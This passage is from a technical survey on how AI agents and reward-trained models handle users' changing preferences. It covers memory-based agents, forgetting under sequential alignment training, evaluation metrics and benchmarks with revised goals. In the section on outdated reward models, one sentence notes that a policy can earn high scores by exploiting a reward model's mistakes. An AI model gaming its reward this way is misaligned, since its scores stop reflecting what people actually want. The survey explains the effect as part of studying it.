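The O means "at most a constant multiple of", and in this proof the constant is one. Because the agent that always knows the current preference makes no mistakes, this is also a bound on dynamic regret. For 1,000 tasks, four changes, 20% ambiguous requests and three possible answers to each question, it gives the following:

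| Questions per ambiguous request | Mistakes, at most | Questions in total, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 0 |
| 1 | 71 | 200 |
| 2 | 26 | 400 |
| 3 | 11 | 600 |

The bound measures mistakes but not the burden of answering questions. Liang and colleagues note that the second term almost vanishes if the agent asks about log_m T questions each time. Here that would mean seven questions before each ambiguous request, or 1,400 in total, which few users would tolerate. Their experiments allow only one question per task. However, the bound assumes that a fixed share of requests stays ambiguous, but an agent that stores the answers should need to ask less often as it learns.

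The analysis also requires truthful answers, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

### Performance before and after a change

Liang and colleagues tested their method in four phases. In the first, an agent based on the 2024 model GPT-4o learned the preferences of simulated users over several passes through the same tasks. The second phase tested the agent on new tasks without questions or corrections. In the third, the users' preferences changed and the agent repeated the original learning tasks. The fourth tested it on new tasks under the new preferences.

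In the household tasks, a robot had to fetch or put away the right item for each of 40 users. In the shopping tasks, the agent had to choose one of three products for each of 20 users, or buy nothing if none was suitable. The table gives the success rates in the two test phases.

| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
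| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Questions and corrections | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

The paper's discussion gives 67.9% and 70.5% as results from after the change, but the results table lists them under the test before the change.

Most of the benefit comes from corrections. Adding questions as well raised the household score after the change by only half a point, less than the margin of error, and the shopping score by 3.4 points. Questions were more useful at the start, when they spared the user a series of wrong guesses.

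After the change, the question-only agent did worse than an agent with no memory in the household tasks, but much better in the shopping tasks. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with a different memory system, and when they replaced either the agent's model or the simulated user's with GPT-4.1. In the household tasks, the new preferences were the reverse of the old ones. A user who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy, for example, now wanted an energy drink, so an agent that followed its old notes would make the wrong choice. The new preferences may also have been easier to guess, since the agent with no memory improved by 12.5 points.

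In the shopping tasks, every agent with a memory did much better after users' preferences changed than before. Liang and colleagues reshuffled each user's preferences at random, so some old notes stayed correct by chance, but that can't explain the increase. Outdated notes may have led agents to reject all three products, which is the right answer when none is suitable. The researchers don't discuss the increase, so it would be a mistake to treat the shopping scores as a measure of how well the agents recovered from the change.

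### Why a confident agent stops noticing changes

The question-only agent asks a question when its notes leave a request ambiguous. Once it has noted that Avery's favourite drink is herbal tea, a request for Avery's favourite drink no longer seems ambiguous, so it doesn't ask again. Liang and colleagues found that the agent rarely asked anything after the change, even though it was consistently wrong.

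The 250-mistake result describes the same behaviour, and it depends on the agent not expecting the preference to change. An agent that knew the preference would change would become less sure of its note over time and start asking again. If a favourite has a 2% chance of changing between consecutive requests, a note is about 82% likely to still be correct after 10 requests and about 50% likely after 34. A record could store the date the user last confirmed each note, so that the agent could ask again once the note is old enough.

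Occasional checks require few questions relative to the mistakes they prevent. If preferences change four times in 1,000 requests and the agent checks every 22 requests, it asks about 45 questions. It finds each change after 11 requests on average, so it makes about as many mistakes. The agent can therefore follow changes without corrections, although corrections reveal them sooner and without extra questions.

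An agent can also stop learning because of what it chooses to show. Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, studied a system that writes summaries of product reviews for individual users. It sorts review sentences into ten topics, called aspects, and keeps a weight for each that represents how much the user cares about it. It picks sentences that match the current weights, has a language model turn them into a summary, and receives a single score for the summary from the user. It then updates the weight wₖ of each aspect by

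wₖ ← wₖ exp(η(f − b)zₖ),

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Here f is the user's score, b is a baseline based on earlier scores, zₖ is the aspect's share of the summary and η controls the speed of learning.

If an aspect isn't in the summary, zₖ is zero and the score contains no direct information about it. A system that always picks the best sentences according to its current weights therefore keeps collecting evidence about the aspects it already weights highly. If the user loses interest in fragrance and starts to care about packaging, low scores will reduce the weight on fragrance, but they won't show that packaging should replace it.

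The baseline can make this worse. Suppose the user's scores fall from 0.7 to 0.4 after a change and stay there, and the baseline moves a tenth of the way towards the latest score each time. At first f − b is −0.3, but after 20 more summaries it is about −0.04, so the system has almost stopped responding to the user's dissatisfaction.

Roy and colleagues address this by choosing sentences partly at random, favouring better matches, and reducing the randomness over time. They also give every aspect a minimum weight. They need the minimum to prove a regret bound, but it should also speed up recovery. With two aspects, if favourable scores raise the odds on the neglected one by 20% each round, it takes 26 rounds to reach equal weight from 0.01, and 51 from 0.0001.

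In a simulation with ten aspects, the user's interest moved gradually from one aspect to another. The system with random selection shifted its weights to the new aspect after a delay, while the one that always chose the best match recovered much less. This is some evidence that random selection helps, but the advantage may depend on the number of aspects. In a separate test, also with ten aspects, learning from feedback improved the match between summaries and preferences by 0.297 with random selection and by almost nothing without it. With 15, 20 or 25 aspects, the two methods did about equally well.

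Roy and colleagues also put recent scores and sentences into the prompt of a small language model, Gemma-3-4B, and let it choose the sentences. When this system started with no information about the user, its final average score was 0.474, barely above the 0.468 it reached without recent scores in the prompt. The system with explicit weights reached 0.701. The comparison covered only three simulated users, and a larger model might make better use of the feedback.

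Random choices are reasonable when a bad one only makes a summary slightly less useful. But an agent that books flights shouldn't buy an overnight ticket to find out whether the traveller still dislikes overnight flights. It would have to ask, or include an overnight flight among the options it presents.

### Whether one correction repairs a change

The bound for PAHF assumes that one correction after each change is enough to make the agent act correctly until the next change. This is plausible when someone switches from Coke to Sprite. But someone who gives up sugar may have to correct the agent about drinks, then snacks, then desserts. If each change affects r separate notes and each correction repairs one of them, changes can cause rK mistakes instead of K.

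PAHF's own shopping test violates the assumption. The test has ten kinds of product with three features each, and the change reshuffles the user's preferences for all 30 features. A correction mentions only the feature that made the chosen product unsuitable. Four such changes could therefore cause at least 120 mistakes, compared with four in the bound. The household results don't fit the assumption either, since the agent still failed almost a third of the final tests after repeated corrections. Those tests used new situations and allowed no feedback, so the agent may have failed some of them by applying its notes badly.

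Gan, Gong and Liu (2026) provide a more direct test in *Harness Evolution as Learning*. They tested an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from 2025, on five fixed preferences about text messages and payments, such as starting messages with a greeting. After each of 24 tasks, the agent received complaints about what it got wrong and updated its memory. It violated 88% of the applicable preferences without a memory and 7% with a full written description of them.

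| How the agent updates its memory | Violations after 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Adds to and edits a list of up to 12 notes (ACE) | about 48% |
| Replaces the old note filed under the same key (TEPA) | about 48% |
| Turns complaints into automatic checks and retries (TRACE) | about 57% |
| Keeps its last three reflections (Reflexion) | close to 88% |

The first three methods learned most in the first six tasks, and then levelled off or got worse. Part of the reason is that, for two of the five preferences, the user complained about part of a payment note without saying what they wanted there. If all five preferences came up equally often, an agent that learned the other three perfectly and always failed these two would have a violation rate of 40%, so ACE and TEPA may have learned most of what the feedback contained.

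Incomplete feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Gan and colleagues also tried corrections that specified the desired behaviour in full. An agent that rewrote its whole memory after each correction still ended with a violation rate of about 78%, while a similar agent that received only the ordinary complaints ended at 69%. With 18 test runs per seed and three seeds, the difference may not mean much, but both rates are far from 7%. The user's preferences never changed, so the agent failed to learn a fixed target from repeated corrections, which should be easier than following a moving one.

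Gan and colleagues prove that more feedback doesn't always solve this. If the update rule tends to disturb even the best available record, the agent settles into a state with some permanent error. The theorem assumes this persistent bias, so it explains how learning could stall but doesn't show that this happened in the experiment.

### Preferences that a written note doesn't secure

A correct note is enough for some preferences. When Gan and colleagues told the agent to sign text messages with the user's first name, violations fell from 100% to zero. A rule for the format of payment notes reduced violations from 100% to 7%. But a description often wasn't enough for preferences that require counting or arithmetic.

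| Preference | Violations with a written rule | When a program rejects wrong attempts | When a program works out the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| End each message with a checksum, the remainder after dividing its length by 7 | 50% | 38% | 17% |
| Pay with the card the user habitually uses | 78% | 39% | 0% |
| End each payment note with the total paid to that person so far | 44% | 0% | 0% |

Gan and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem about the limits of notes. The theorem assumes that a note changes how often the model uses each behaviour it learned in training but adds no new behaviours. If none of these behaviours gets the running total right more than 60% of the time, no mixture of them can either. A program that edits the agent's actions doesn't have this limit, because it can insert the correct total.

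The theorem assumes that notes only reweight existing behaviours, which is debatable because a note could also explain how to do the calculation step by step. The experiment also made calculation unusually hard, because the model couldn't run code and could make only one function call at a time, with the values written out. A current agent with a code interpreter would probably find the checksum easy.

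The card preference was difficult because the written rule didn't name the card, so the agent had to infer it from a log of which cards the user had accepted. The successful program calculated each card's acceptance rate and put the name of the best one in the prompt. This was also a written note, but the model could follow it because the program had already done the statistics.

The same division of labour can help with the traveller's 150-dollar rule. A program could compare the fares whenever they change and add "overnight flights are currently allowed" to the prompt when the condition holds. The agent could still make the wrong choice. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues examined failures including one in which an agent correctly identified a cheaper option as newly acceptable and then chose a more expensive one.

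### When more notes make things worse

Adding notes helps only up to a point. In another experiment, Gan and colleagues gave the agent between 0 and 150 statements about eight preferences, all of which a language model had derived from users' complaints. Violations fell from about 77% with no statements to 20% with ten, then rose to 25–27% with 20 or more, even though every statement was about a preference that counted towards the score.

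Gan and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between covering more preferences and having less evidence for each statement. Suppose there are d preferences, L statements and n pieces of feedback divided equally among the statements, and each piece is correct with probability ½ + a. They show that the extra error compared with an ideal agent is at most

(d − L)/d + L exp(−2a²⌊n/L⌋),

where the first term becomes zero once L reaches d, and ⌊n/L⌋ is n/L rounded down. With eight preferences, 200 pieces of feedback and 80% accuracy, the bound is 0.50 for four statements, 0.09 for eight, 0.27 for ten and 0.67 for twelve.

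The match with the experiment is loose because the longer lists drew on the same fixed pool of statements and eventually repeated them, so the evidence behind each statement didn't shrink as the list grew. Weaker paraphrases further down the pool, or clutter, could explain the rise equally well. Whatever the explanation, an agent that adds a new note after every correction will probably end up with a worse record than one that merges or replaces its notes, provided merging doesn't delete preferences the person still holds.

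## What forgetting and contradiction do to a trained reward or policy

A trained reward model or policy holds all of someone's preferences in the same weights, so training on one can change the others. If the preferences are kept in a record instead, a developer can edit them one line at a time.

Suppose a traveller has always chosen early flights and aisle seats, then switches to late flights, and a developer trains the model further on the new choices. The model may lose the preference for aisle seats, which the traveller still has. It may keep recommending early flights. Or it may blend the old and new choices and treat early and late flights as almost equally good. Research on *continual learning*, in which a model learns a series of tasks, usually calls any decline on earlier tasks forgetting, even when the traveller would want the change, as with no longer recommending early flights.

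### How one comparison changes another

Take a reward model that multiplies each feature of an option by a weight and adds up the results. For any comparison, let d be the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one, and let w be the weights. The model then favours the chosen option by a margin of w · d, and the Bradley-Terry loss is −log sigmoid(w · d). A training step of size η on a new comparison moves the weights against the gradient of this loss, which changes them by

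Δw = η (1 − sigmoid(w · d_new)) d_new.

The margin on an old comparison is w · d_old, so it changes by

Δw · d_old = η (1 − sigmoid(w · d_new)) (d_new · d_old).

The new comparison strengthens the old preference if the last factor, d_new · d_old, is positive and weakens it if the factor is negative. The middle factor is largest when the model ranks the options in the new comparison wrongly, so the choices to which it gave the lowest probability also interfere most.

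Suppose the first feature measures how much cheaper a flight is, in hundreds of dollars, and the second measures its comfort. The traveller once chose a flight that was 100 dollars cheaper and half a point more comfortable than the alternative, so d_old = (1, 0.5). With w = (1, 0), the model weights only price, and its margin on this choice is 1. The traveller now picks a flight that costs 100 dollars more and is half a point more comfortable, so d_new = (−1, 0.5). The margin on this new choice is −1, so the middle factor is 0.73. Since d_new · d_old = −0.75, one step with η = 1 lowers the old margin by 0.55, from 1 to about 0.45. Two more steps on the same comparison lower it to 0.06 and then to −0.21, so the model now ranks the old choice wrongly.

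The two choices are consistent, however. The traveller may have cared only about comfort all along, and w = (0, 2) gives both choices a margin of 1. Training on both comparisons together would move the model towards weights like these. The model lost the old preference only because it was trained on the comparisons one after the other.

In a real contradiction, d_new = −d_old, so no weights can give both a positive margin. Training on equal numbers of each produces a margin of zero, and a larger model would do no better unless its input showed what had changed.

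In a neural network, the gradients of the two margins replace d_new and d_old, and the formula holds approximately for small steps.

### Learning two objectives in turn

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, measured interference in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the model with DPO on one objective and then on another, using four datasets and both orders. The training changed only *adapters*, small sets of added weights equal to about 1% of the model. The scores below are for the objective learned first and show the share of test comparisons on which the model favoured the chosen response more strongly than the original model did, so 50% is neutral.

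| Dataset | Learned first | Learned second | Score after first stage | Score after second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% |
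| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | 82.4% | 84.1% |

Five of the eight objectives trained first declined, but all of them stayed above neutral. These averages combine gains and losses on individual comparisons. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the model's margin still rose on 39% of the helpfulness comparisons, and it fell most on those where the model had been most confident.

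The effect of one objective on another was often visible before the second stage began. On HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness alone lowered the helpfulness score from 50% to 38.1%, and when harmlessness came second, it undid about two thirds of what the model had learned about helpfulness. On UltraFeedback, training on instruction following raised the honesty score to 84.3% before the model had seen any honesty data. In six of the eight sequences, the second objective moved the first objective's score in the same direction as it did when trained alone. The exceptions were verbosity and PKU-SafeRLHF's harmlessness, which barely affected the other objective when trained alone but lowered its score by 9 or 10 points when they came second. A developer could therefore run this kind of test, which takes little compute, before adding an objective, but it wouldn't catch every loss.

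The interference formula suggests that the gradients of conflicting objectives should point in opposite directions. Bhandari and colleagues found them almost perpendicular, with average cosines between −0.007 and 0.028, and concluded that direct opposition is probably not the main cause of the losses. They call this evidence suggestive. The measured cosines may well understate the opposition, because a gradient computed from a small batch of comparisons is very noisy, and noise pulls the cosine towards zero. If the real signal made up a tenth of each gradient's length and the rest were independent noise, a true cosine of −0.7 would appear as −0.007.

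### Replaying old comparisons

The simplest protection against forgetting is *replay*, which mixes some of the old comparisons into the new training data. How much to replay depends on whether the old preferences still hold. Suppose the traveller chose early flights in 1,000 old comparisons and late flights in 1,000 new ones. If the developer replays all the old data, the best-fitting probability that the traveller prefers early flights is 50%. It falls to 17% if the developer replays a fifth of the old data, and to 5% with a twentieth. The new data may contain no comparisons about seats, so even 50 replayed comparisons could protect the preference for the aisle. A small amount of replay is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows which preferences have changed. If the developer does know, it is better to remove the superseded comparisons from the replayed data, or at least give them less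 weight.

*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a more elaborate form of replay on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The model learned six tasks in turn, including helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, and another language model scored its answers.

| Training method | Average final score | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One task after another | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| Ordinary replay | 49.1 | −6.7 |
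| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| All six tasks together | 57.0 | Not applicable |

LifeAlign replays old data with the loss

−(1 − sigmoid(r))² log sigmoid(r),

where r is DPO's implicit reward margin. The squared factor reduces the weight of comparisons that the model already ranks correctly. It is 0.78 when the model is wrong by a margin of 2, 0.25 when it is indifferent and 0.01 when it is right by a margin of 2.

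After each task, LifeAlign also halves the part of the weight change that overlaps with earlier changes. This step seems to matter more than the new loss. With this step and an ordinary loss, the average change on earlier tasks was close to zero, while with the new loss alone it was −4.5. LifeAlign's advantage over replay depends on the model. With Mistral-7B, its final score was 60.1 and ordinary replay's was 59.4.

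Li and colleagues define success as doing well on the current task and every earlier one. If a later task reversed an earlier preference, both parts of their method would interfere with learning the new one. Once the model has learned that the traveller likes late flights, its ranking contradicts the replayed choices of early flights, so the loss gives those choices the most weight. LifeAlign also halves the part of an update that lies along the direction of earlier training, which could leave the model indifferent between early and late flights. Suppose earlier training raised the weight on early flights from 0 to 2, and new training would lower it to −2. This change of −4 lies entirely along the old direction, so LifeAlign would halve it to −2, leaving the weight at 0.

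### Penalties for moving away from earlier policies

A developer who can't keep the old data can penalise the new policy for departing from the old one. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes continual alignment as satisfying current preferences while preserving "historically validated alignment behavior". It also notes that the target of alignment changes over time, which makes it unclear how much of the old behaviour to protect.

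An early method of this type came from Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *CPPO*. For each answer x that the policy generates, CPPO maximises

α(x) L(x) − β(x) (log π(x) − log π_prev(x))²,

where L is the usual reinforcement-learning objective, π the new policy and π_prev the policy before the current task. The weights α and β control how much the policy learns from an answer and how much it preserves. If an answer is likely and scores well, CPPO raises both weights. If it is likely but scores badly, CPPO raises α and lowers β, so the policy is free to stop producing it.

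Zhang and colleagues tested this with small GPT-2 models that learned to summarise Reddit posts about relationships and then posts on other topics. During training on the other topics, the score on relationship posts fell by 0.08 from 2.63 under ordinary reinforcement learning, but rose by 0.16 from 3.18 with CPPO. In LifeAlign's six-task test, however, a reimplementation of CPPO lost 10.2 points on earlier tasks, about as much as training with no protection against forgetting.

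CPPO could in principle drop a preference that a newer one has replaced, because the current reward model sets the weights. But Zhang and colleagues assume that the new reward model agrees with the previous one on old prompts, and they train it with a penalty that keeps its parameters close to their earlier values. After training on the other topics, its accuracy on comparisons of relationship summaries fell from 74.4% to 69.7% without the penalty, but only to 72.0% with it. Accuracy on the new topics was almost the same either way. The penalty helps if readers still want the same kind of summary, but it would also slow the reward model's adjustment if they had changed their minds.

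Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *COPR*, used the formula behind DPO to work out the ideal policy for each task:

π\*ₜ(y|x) ∝ π_(t−1)(y|x) exp(rₜ(x, y)/β).

COPR compares the probabilities of only the responses people have ranked, so it doesn't need the normalising constant. It then trains the policy to match the ideal one. A second paper on the method, also called *COPR* (2024), adds a constraint for each earlier task. On a sample of that task's prompts, the policy may not move further from the task's ideal policy than it was when the current training began. The penalty for violating a constraint grows until the policy satisfies it.

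The second paper tested COPR by training Llama-7B to answer questions, summarise posts and complete film reviews positively. COPR's average score after all three tasks was 0.774, compared with 0.758 for DPO with replay and 0.700 for COPR without the constraints. When COPR replayed 1% of the old data instead of 5%, its score fell only to 0.764. DPO with replay lost slightly less performance on earlier tasks, so COPR's lead came from learning new tasks better.

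COPR's growing penalty is useful when a policy can satisfy both old and new preferences. If the traveller reverses a choice between the same two flights, the policy can't satisfy both. The penalty for abandoning early flights then keeps growing until it outweighs the new preference, so COPR would enforce the old one.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Some training methods stay close to the old policy without a penalty for moving away from it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. When the models performed equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had lost much less of their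 earlier ability.

The best predictor of forgetting was the *KL divergence* between the original and new policies, which measures how differently they distribute probability over answers. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it only on prompts from the new task, so a developer can monitor it without old data. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment, where measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, it explained 71%.

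Reinforcement learning keeps the divergence small because it learns from the model's own answers. Suppose a policy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and both B and C are correct. Rewarding correct answers removes A and leaves B and C in their original proportions, at 60% and 40%. Of all the policies that are always right, this is the closest to the original. Supervised training on examples that all use C would move the policy much further without making it more accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues prove this result in general for rewards of 0 or 1. Their theorem measures divergence in the opposite direction from their best predictor, but the theorem's direction also explained 93% of the variation in the image experiment.

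Reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the model it produces, and other methods can produce a similar one. In the image experiment, supervised training on examples chosen to minimise the divergence forgot even less than reinforcement learning. A method that used only the model's own correct answers retained about as much as one that also used wrong answers.

These experiments measured skills, which a developer always wants to keep. With preferences, a policy that changes as little as possible will keep whatever the new reward doesn't penalise. This preserves the preference for an aisle seat, but also any outdated preference that the new data don't cover. Reinforcement learning may also struggle to reverse a strong preference, because it can reward only answers the policy produces. If one in 1,000 answers includes a late flight and the developer samples eight answers per prompt, fewer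 than 1% of prompts will produce a late flight to reward.

### Preparing a policy for later training

The remedies so far apply when the new training takes place. A company that releases a model can't control how its customers will fine-tune it, so Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, try to protect the original policy in advance. Their method, FRPO, looks for a policy π that maximises

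min over Q of E_Q[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where Q is any policy within a set KL divergence of π. In other words, it maximises the reward that would remain after the most damaging later change of limited size. The minimum has a closed form, and with a fixed setting λ, FRPO replaces the average reward with

−λ log E[exp(−r/λ)].

This gives more weight to bad answers. If a policy earns 1 on three quarters of its answers and 0 on the rest, its average reward is 0.75. With λ = 0.2, FRPO values it at only 0.27, but values a policy that always earns 0.7 at 0.7. FRPO gives the consistent policy a higher value because even a small later change can make an inconsistent policy's bad answers more common.

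In one test, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to score about 73% on a set of mathematics problems, using either FRPO or GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. They then fine-tuned each version on 25,000 coding examples. The GRPO version fell to 42.3% in mathematics and the best FRPO version to 64.5%, while both scored about 62% in coding. With other values of λ, FRPO's mathematics score ranged from 44.5% to 63.1%. FRPO also preserved more of a model's safety training when the researchers fine-tuned it on general instructions or school mathematics.

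This resistance is what FRPO is meant to provide for safety rules, but it may be a drawback when one person's tastes change, because FRPO protects the original reward whatever the reason for the later training. The coding results show that a model trained with FRPO can still learn something unrelated, but the experiments didn't test whether later training could reverse the preference that FRPO had trained.

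### Why measures of forgetting mislead

Zhang and colleagues, in their first paper on COPR, adopted the standard measures of continual learning for preferences. Let a(k, j) be the score on task j after the model has trained on task k. *Average accuracy* is the mean of a(k, j) over all tasks so far. *Backward transfer* is the average change on the earlier tasks since the model learned them:

1/(k − 1) × Σ [a(k, j) − a(j, j)], summed over j < k.

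The *forgetting measure* is similar, but it subtracts the current score from the best earlier one. All three treat the old labels as permanently correct.

Suppose a model scores 0.95 on both aisle seats and early flights, and then the traveller switches to late flights. The new task uses the same pairs of flights with the labels reversed, so the scores for early and late flights always add up to 1.

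| What the model does after the switch | Aisle | Early | Late | Backward transfer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts correctly | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.45 | 0.65 |
| Doesn't change | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Blends old and new | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.23 | 0.65 |
| Loses the aisle and keeps early flights | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.45 | 0.35 |

The model that ignores the traveller's change of mind has the best backward transfer. The model that does everything right and the one that does everything wrong have the same backward transfer. Average accuracy falls when a model forgets the aisle-seat preference, but it is the same whether the model adapts to the change or does nothing, because every point gained on late flights is lost on early ones.

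A better test would label each preference as still held or superseded at test time and score the two groups separately. For preferences the person still holds, the change in accuracy measures forgetting. For superseded preferences, the test should report accuracy under the new labels and the share of answers that follow the old ones. Questions need at least one option that the person never preferred, to distinguish outdated answers from a general loss of ability. To detect blending, the test should also record the model's probabilities or repeat each question several times.

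Tests of assistants that read a user's history have begun to separate these scores. In HorizonBench, Li and colleagues report accuracy on changed and unchanged preferences separately and count answers that fit a superseded preference, while *PersonaMem-v3* reports how often an assistant relies on an expired preference. The studies of sequential training described above don't separate the scores. Their later tasks mostly add new objectives, so high retention is usually the right goal within each experiment. However, the results don't show how well a method would follow a person who changes their mind.

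### Outdated reward models and unfamiliar outputs

A reward model can also start to fail when nobody has retrained it. One possible cause is that people have changed, as some participants may have in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues. Another is that the policy has changed. A reward model learns from comparisons between outputs of earlier policies, and an improved policy may produce answers unlike any of these. The policy can then earn high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. CPPO's developers therefore measured their results with a second, larger reward model not used to train the policy.

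In both cases, people will disagree with the reward model about the policy's latest answers, so this disagreement alone doesn't identify the cause. A developer can find the cause by also asking people to judge some of the original pairs of answers again.

| Cause of the errors | Accuracy on old answers with original labels | Accuracy on old answers with new labels | Accuracy on current answers with new labels |
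|---|---|---|---|
| People's preferences have changed | High | Low | Low |
| The policy's answers are unfamiliar | High | High | Low |
| Later training has damaged the reward model | Low | Low | Uncertain |

The last row describes what happened to CPPO's unprotected reward model, whose accuracy on relationship posts fell although the labels stayed the same.

As a policy improves, its answers may become so similar in quality that people disagree about which is better, which lowers the reward model's accuracy even if the model itself has not gotten worse. Having two people judge each pair shows how much agreement is possible. If the reward model agrees with people on 62% of the current pairs and people agree with each other on only 65%, the model is doing about as well as it can.

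The two main causes also call for different repairs. If the answers are unfamiliar, the developer should collect comparisons of current answers and keep all the old ones, which are still correct. A stronger penalty for moving away from the reference policy helps too, because it keeps the policy close to answers the reward model can score reliably. If people's preferences have changed, the old comparisons are part of the problem, and a stronger penalty would make it worse. Repeating Ouyang and colleagues' procedure provides the data for either repair, but the developer still has to decide whether to keep the old comparisons.

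## Testing agents whose goal is revised during a task

To test whether an agent follows a user's current goal, researchers need tasks in which following an earlier goal gives a different result. Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest flight to Boston and then says it must be nonstop. If the cheapest flight is already nonstop, an agent that ignores the second instruction will still choose correctly.

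To avoid this problem, Zhang, Cao and colleagues designed IntentFlux, the test they used to evaluate StateForge. They start from existing tasks that a program can grade, such as writing a function that passes hidden tests. A language model then plays a user who reveals and changes the requirements over a conversation. The user's final requirements always match the original request, so the original grader still works.

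The conversations contain two kinds of outdated information. A *variant* is a value that the user later replaces, such as a different programming language. A *decoy* is an extra requirement that the user later withdraws. Zhang, Cao and colleagues keep a decoy only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict. For the traveller, "it must leave before noon" would be a useful decoy only if it ruled out the correct flight.

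A wrong answer doesn't prove that the agent followed an old instruction, because it may have made an ordinary mistake. The test therefore compares the agent's answer in each conversation with its answer when the same final task is given in a single message.

### How far performance falls

Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested eight models on 125 tasks at three levels of difficulty. The levels allowed up to one, three or five variants per requirement and the same number of decoys per conversation, though most conversations contained fewer. In a larger set of 627 tasks, the average number of outdated items rose from 1.6 at the easy level to 4.7 at the hard level, and the average length rose from 13 turns to 37.

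| Model | Fully correct when given directly | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 34.4% | 24.0% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4% | 36.8% | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 26.4% |
| GLM 5.2 | 57.6% | 36.8% | 30.4% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 37.6% | 26.4% | 22.4% |
| HY3 | 59.2% | 32.8% | 30.4% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0% | 44.8% | 31.2% | 19.2% |
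| Qwen3.5-122B | 59.2% | 28.8% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

The first column understates performance because the definition of success is strict. The 42 tasks (of 125) that involve describing a table or summarising documents count as solved only if the answer gets a perfect score, and Gemini 3.5 Flash never got one. Of the other 83 tasks, it solved 79 (95%) when it received them directly and 33 (40%) in the hardest conversations.

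### Whether length explains the fall

Models often do worse in long conversations, so revisions might explain little of the fall. Zhang, Cao and colleagues checked this by giving Qwen3.5-122B all the final requirements in the first message, followed by messages confirming that nothing had changed. These conversations had the same number of turns as those with revisions. The scores below include partial credit.

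| Type of task | Single message | Same length, no revisions | With revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Database queries | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.571 |
| Function calls | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.667 |
| School mathematics | 0.952 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Describing tables | 0.499 | 0.497 | 0.219 |
| Summaries | 0.294 | 0.321 | 0.188 |
| All 125 tasks | 0.778 | 0.734 | 0.469 |

Length alone caused a loss of 0.044, all of it in mathematics, compared with a total loss of 0.309. The model did equally badly on mathematics with and without revisions, which Zhang, Cao and colleagues attribute to the model committing to an answer too early.

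The control rules out length as the main cause, but it doesn't isolate the effect of revisions. It gives the model the whole request at the start, while the other conversations both reveal requirements gradually and revise them, so the remaining gap of 0.265 combines the two effects. The control also covers only one model. That model got 40% of the tasks with revisions fully correct in this run, compared with 23% to 29% in the main test, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over directly.

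Revisions also hurt performance on function calls, in which a model has to choose a software function and fill in its inputs, but adding more revisions made little difference. On the 21 function-calling tasks in the main test, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved six fewer at the easy level, nine fewer at the medium level and seven fewer at the hard level than when it received the task directly. On the 627 tasks, its function-calling score rose from 69 out of 105 at the easy level to 74 at the hard level, a difference that could easily be chance.

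### How a summary at the end hides the problem

A simulated user who summarises the request before the agent finishes can give away the answer and hide the agent's difficulty with revisions. Zhang, Cao and colleagues found this when they tested Qwen3.5-122B on 100 tasks in simulated delivery, shopping and travel services. The agent's average score was 0.697 when it received the final request directly. When the user revised the request during the task, the agent scored 0.720 if the user restated the complete request in the closing turns and 0.594 if the user didn't.

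This result concerns partial credit only. The agent fully completed 19% of the tasks in all three conditions.

An agent could get the same benefit in practice by reading the request back to the user before it acts. If the agent had lost track of a revision, the user could then correct it.

### Revisions on real websites

DynaRev, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues released in October 2026, has 181 tasks on live websites, averaging seven requirements each. In 76 tasks the user only adds requirements, in 62 the user replaces one outright, and in 43 the user replaces one only if a condition holds on the website, as with the Boston traveller's 150-dollar rule.

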